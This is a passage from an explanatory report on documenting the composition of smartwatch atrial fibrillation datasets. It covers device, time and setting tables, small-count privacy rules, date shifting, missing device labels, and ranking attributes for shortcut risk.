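| Device | A, version 1 | 300 | 28,000 (40%) | 50 | 3,000 (10%) |
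| | A, version 2 | 260 | 24,500 (35%) | 140 | 16,500 (55%) |
| | B | 165 | 12,600 (18%) | 85 | 7,500 (25%) |
| | C | 25 | 1,400 (2%) | 25 | 1,500 (5%) |
| | Unknown | 70 | 3,500 (5%) | 30 | 1,500 (5%) |
| Month | April to June 2026 | 500 | 42,000 (60%) | 130 | 12,000 (40%) |
| | July to September 2026 | 450 | 28,000 (40%) | 230 | 18,000 (60%) |
| | October to March | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hour | Midnight to 6 am | 610 | 28,000 (40%) | 265 | 12,000 (40%) |
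| | 6 am to midnight | 700 | 42,000 (60%) | 300 | 18,000 (60%) |
| Setting | Hospital | 90 | 7,000 (10%) | 40 | 3,000 (10%) |
| | Daily life | 610 | 63,000 (90%) | 260 | 27,000 (90%) |
| Watch | Owned | 540 | 56,000 (80%) | 230 | 24,000 (80%) |
| | Issued | 160 | 14,000 (20%) | 70 | 6,000 (20%) |

The second table shows the number of people by device and diagnosis, along with the test results. The model gives one answer per person, and the margins of error are approximate, at 95% confidence.

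| Device | Training: with AF / without | Test: with AF, correct | Test: without AF, correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 / 374 | 21 of 24 | 126 of 136 | 91.9% ± 4 |
| B | 33 / 132 | 13 of 17 | 57 of 68 | 82.4% ± 8 |
| C | 20 / 5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 80.0% ± 16 |
| Unknown | 21 / 49 | 7 of 9 | 18 of 21 | 83.3% ± 13 |
| All | 140 / 560 | 61 of 70 | 201 of 230 | 87.3% ± 4 |

Counting both people and hours shows that data from watch A makes up 75% of the training hours but comes from only 63% of the people. The percentages also help readers catch mistakes, like the one in the LSM-2 paper.

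The software rows show that version 1 supplied 40% of the training hours but only 10% of the test hours. The result for watch A therefore mostly describes version 2, which the target population will use. A reader would not know this without the training and test columns side by side.

The row of zeros shows that nobody has tested the model in winter, although people will use it all year. The night hours make up a quarter of the day but 40% of the data, so the test probably includes a larger share of sleep than an ordinary day does. The last four rows let readers compare the data with the target population, who will wear their own watches outside hospital.

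The "unknown" row matters most for the rarest devices. Watch C's share would more than triple, from 2% to 7%, if all the unknown training hours came from it, while the same hours would raise watch A's share only from 75% to 80%.

In the counts by device and diagnosis, 80% of the people who wore watch C have AF, compared with 15% of those who wore watch A. In the test, the model classified all 25 people with watch C as having AF, including the five who did not. It could have reached the same 80% accuracy from the type of watch alone, without using the pulse data. Five people without AF are too few to prove that this happened, but the result is no evidence that the model works on watch C.

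A reader who knows the target population's mix of watches can forecast accuracy in use. Watches A and B contribute 0.3 × 91.9 + 0.6 × 82.4 = 77 percentage points, and watch C could add from 0 to 10. Accuracy in use should be between 77% and 87%, before allowing for sampling error. This assumes that AF is as common among each watch's users as it was in the test, but a reader can correct for any difference using the separate results for people with and without AF.

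The team should note whether it counted the hours before or after removing poor recordings. It should also label every recording with its device, time and setting.

### Privacy and small groups

Publishing small counts can help someone identify a participant. In *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* (2019), Simon, Shortreed and colleagues explain that the risk comes from small groups of records with a unique combination of details that also appear in an outside source. A rare watch is such a detail if a participant's coworkers have seen them wearing it.

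The All of Us Research Program's *Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy* forbids researchers from publishing any count of 1 to 20 participants, though elsewhere it describes the limit as fewer than 20. Zero is allowed. The policy also forbids percentages and other figures from which a reader could work out a small count. To comply, researchers may merge groups, use coarser categories or leave cells blank. *How to comply with the All of Us Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy* also lets them write "<=20" for a small group if they put the same sign before the total.

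To hide one number, researchers often have to report another less precisely. In Patten and colleagues' table of people who brought their own Fitbit, the exact counts by race leave 57 people unaccounted for. Some are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander (reported as "<20") and the rest preferred not to answer (reported as "<60"). If the table gave the exact number who preferred not to answer, anyone could subtract it from 57 to find the number of Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander participants.

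The same rule would leave the first table of the model report unchanged, because its smallest count above zero is 25. But it would hide six of the sixteen counts of people by watch and diagnosis in the second table. Merging watches B and C with the unknown devices would solve this:

| Device | Training: with AF / without | Test: with AF / without | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 / 374 | 24 / 136 | 91.9% |
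| All others | 74 / 186 | 46 / 94 | 82.1% |

A reader could still see the ten-point gap in accuracy and that AF is more common among people with the other watches. The forecast accuracy for the target population would be 85%, which is within the range from the full table. But readers couldn't see that the model had classified everyone with watch C as having AF. The team could warn them about watch C in words, without giving a count.

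Read literally, the rule would also restrict the results, since readers can calculate from an accuracy of 91.9% on 160 people that the model was wrong about 13 of them. Rounding the accuracy to "about 90%" would avoid giving the exact number of errors.

For a single dataset, most of the hidden results would have been too uncertain to use anyway. If a model is right about 70% of the time, a test on ten people has a margin of error of about 28 points. Hiding results does more harm when researchers want to combine datasets. Five datasets with 15 people each on a rare watch would give 75 people, enough for a rough estimate, but researchers couldn't separate out that group if every publisher had merged the watch into "other".

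Publishers can reduce this loss by combining counts for watches that share a sensor, listing rare models without counts, and giving approved researchers the full table. All of Us also makes rare exceptions. It allowed *Association of step counts over time with the risk of chronic disease*, a Fitbit study, to print exact counts below 20 because the risk to participants was very low.

If the public can download the raw recordings, hiding the table may do little to protect people. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) reports that an earlier study re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw movement data from the wrist. The paper recommends sharing summaries such as step counts, or limiting access to the recordings. A publisher could do either and still release shares for large groups.

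Some researchers have kept the device and period public and withheld personal details instead. *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people* reports a trial of a distinctive device in a small area over a limited period, and the data included sensitive information about self-harm. The researchers removed all demographic variables from the shared data. This protects participants, but other researchers cannot use the data to check whether results differ by age or race.

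### Privacy and exact times

Publishers often shift each person's dates by a random amount, and the method determines how much information about time remains. *Participant Privacy Protections* describes two levels of access to individual data in All of Us. The Registered Tier moves all of a participant's dates back by the same random number of days, between 1 and 365, while the Controlled Tier keeps the real dates.

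Shifting all of a person's dates by the same amount preserves the intervals between their recordings but not the season. If every recording came from July and all shifts were equally likely, the dates in the Registered Tier would be spread almost evenly over the year. Patten and colleagues could plot seasonal changes in step counts because they used the Controlled Tier.

Shifting dates more carefully keeps most of what a composition report needs. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* reports that the database's publishers moved the dates of hospital stays to between 2100 and 2200 but preserved the time of day, day of the week and approximate season. This hides the true year, but publishers can still give a range of years. The newer MIMIC-IV gives a three-year period for each patient, which was enough for *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational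 Autoencoders* to select patients from 2014 to 2022.

Links to particular events are harder to preserve. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* gives the example of patients waiting for care on a busy day, which researchers cannot study if each patient's dates have been shifted by a different amount. In watch data, the event might be a heatwave or a faulty software update.

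Other fields can reveal the date. *RMS*, which presents a system for monitoring breathing in intensive care, converted old measurement units to the latest ones so that the units would not reveal when a patient was admitted. A software version could also narrow down the date, since a recording made with a version released in May cannot be from April. A publisher that hides exact dates may therefore need to group software versions too.

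The simplest solution is to count the recordings by month and hour before changing the dates, then publish those counts with the altered data. *RMS* does something similar by stating that the training data come from 2008 to 2018 and the test data from 2018 to 2019, although the dates on individual records are false.

### Missing device information

A publisher cannot count devices that nobody recorded. *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data* could suggest only cleaning methods that would suit any Fitbit model, because All of Us did not release the models when the paper came out in 2023. The release that Patten and colleagues describe has device information for nine in ten people, so a publisher can fill part of such a gap later.

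Recording the device at capture is more reliable. An app can save the model, software version, time and time zone with each recording, so each one is matched to the right device even when people switch watches. These automatic fields may not show whether the wearer is in hospital or whether the researchers supplied the watch, so someone has to ask the wearer.

Reconstructing which device made a recording has to rely on traces such as the sampling rate, which rarely identifies a single device model. Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise the device from the signal, much as a neural network distinguished two scanner models almost perfectly in the hip-fracture study. Training requires some recordings from known devices, and any classification errors will carry over into the reported device shares.

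Language models can also search papers for missing details. In October 2026, Arda and colleagues tested how well 24 systems could fill in the 30 Croissant fields from papers about datasets. On the long-answer fields, which include the collection period, a correct answer scored 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Leaving out documented information or inventing an answer also scored 0.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading each paper in a single pass, scored highest, with an average of 0.709 across all fields. More elaborate systems that split the task into steps did worse and left more documented fields empty. The three best systems scored 0.74 to 0.83 for the collection period, but only 24 of the 88 test papers stated one. For the treatment of missing data, they scored only 0.25 to 0.50, on 11 papers.

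These scores are approximate. An earlier Claude model drafted answers and people corrected them, which may have slightly favoured other Claude models. A language model marked the long answers, and its marks were usually more lenient than people's when the two differed. Newer models may do better.

Extracting details from a dataset's paper costs about $0.13, which is cheap enough to try on old datasets. Arda and colleagues recommend using extraction to write a draft for the dataset's creators to check, especially because systems tend to fill in fields that a paper does not cover. But no system can extract a fact that the paper leaves out, and none of the 30 fields covers the recording device. The original team may still have the files needed to count the recordings.

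### Hiding the device on purpose

Contest organisers sometimes hide device information to make a test harder. Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen did this for the 2018 DCASE contest, as they explain in *A Multi-Device Dataset for Urban Acoustic Scene Classification* (2018). They did not tell entrants which device had recorded each test clip, so that systems would have to work across devices instead of adjusting to particular ones. They also added unscored clips to prevent entrants from guessing the device.

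Mesaros and colleagues nevertheless published the number of clips from each device. The evaluation set has 42 hours of ten-second clips, or 15,120 in all:

| Device | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A, high-quality recorder | 4,320 | 28.6% |
| B, Samsung Galaxy S7 | 4,680 | 31.0% |
| C, iPhone SE | 4,680 | 31.0% |
| D, GoPro Hero5 Session | 1,440 | 9.5% |

They also gave the example system's accuracy on each device, which ranged from 63.6% on device A to 27.5% on device D. They were able to report the composition of the test set and the results for each group while keeping the labels on individual clips hidden.

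The organisers supplied device labels in 2025 because, as Schmid and colleagues explain, a developer may know in advance what hardware a model will run on. They still hid the city of each recording. Of the 11 teams that beat the example system, eight adapted their models to the device, including the winners, who scored 61.5%. A team that did not adapt its model came fourth with 59.3%, so the labels were useful but not essential.

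The contest that withheld device labels tested whether a model works on data from an unidentified device, while the one that supplied them tested how well developers can use knowledge of the hardware. Both tests are reasonable, and there is still a case for hiding some details. DCASE, for example, hid the operating conditions for several types of machine in its 2026 task on detecting faulty machines by sound.

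Publishing the shares could in principle help entrants guess the hidden labels. Organisers who worry about this can publish them after the contest closes. Keeping them secret after that doesn't make the contest fairer, and it leaves readers unable to interpret the average score.

### Commercial secrecy and cost

A company might worry that exact device shares would reveal its suppliers, customers or plans. Broad ranges would protect much of this information and still be useful. Suppose a model is 92% accurate on device A and 70% accurate on device B. If the company says only that A supplied 60% to 80% of the test recordings and B supplied the rest, a reader can calculate that overall accuracy is between 83.2% and 87.6%.

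If even a range is too revealing, the company can publish the results for each device with their margins of error, which buyers can use without knowing the shares. This replaces only the test data shares, since buyers can't tell from the results how much training data came from each device. The company can give the training data shares to regulators in confidence. Secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding shares that a company has already published as a chart.

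The amount of work a composition report takes depends mainly on when that work begins. If every recording has a device label and a time, a short program can produce the first table of the model report. Finding out years later which watch each person wore may be difficult or impossible. Testing enough people on every device takes much more work than counting them, but a team can publish the counts and state that some groups are too small for a reliable result.

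### Which attributes to put first

The list of possible attributes is endless: strap tightness, battery level, room temperature and so on. Publishing a table for every combination would be impractical and would create many small groups. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues offer a way to rank attributes in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). Their method measures two things:

- utility, or how strongly the attribute is linked to the label;
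- detectability, or how well a model can infer the attribute from the recording itself.

An attribute such as device type could give a model a shortcut only if it is both strongly associated with the label and easy to detect in the signal. For example, if ill people mostly used one type of watch, a model could not exploit that link unless the watch left a trace in the signal.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a collection of 25,331 skin images, in which the task was to distinguish malignant from benign conditions:

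| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and image size ranked above every patient attribute. The researchers had resized all the images, but a model could still infer the original dimensions, probably because they are a proxy for the camera or clinic. In an experiment with an artificial attribute, a link as strong as these could lower a model's AUROC by about 0.2 in the worst case. A team that reported only age and sex would have missed the attributes most likely to cause problems.

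The method finds possible shortcuts, but it can miss groups for whom a model works badly. Skin colour has a utility of zero in these images, meaning it does not help predict the diagnosis. A model could still be less accurate on dark skin if few of its training images showed it.

A second test should therefore estimate how much each attribute could change accuracy in use, with the same multiplication as in the earlier two-device example. In the model report, watch A accounts for 65% of the test hours but 30% of the target population, and the model is about ten points less accurate on the other watches. Multiplying that accuracy gap by the 35-point difference in watch A's share shows that accuracy could be about 3.5 points lower in use.

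For a new dataset, a team can run both tests on a pilot sample. An attribute that does badly on either test belongs in the main table, and one linked to the label also needs a joint table. Device model, software version, month, hour, setting and ownership are sensible attributes to test first because differences in equipment, time and participants have caused errors in other datasets. The team can leave lower-ranked attributes out of the tables but keep them in the recording files, since an attribute that doesn't matter for detecting AF may matter in a sleep study that uses the same recordings.
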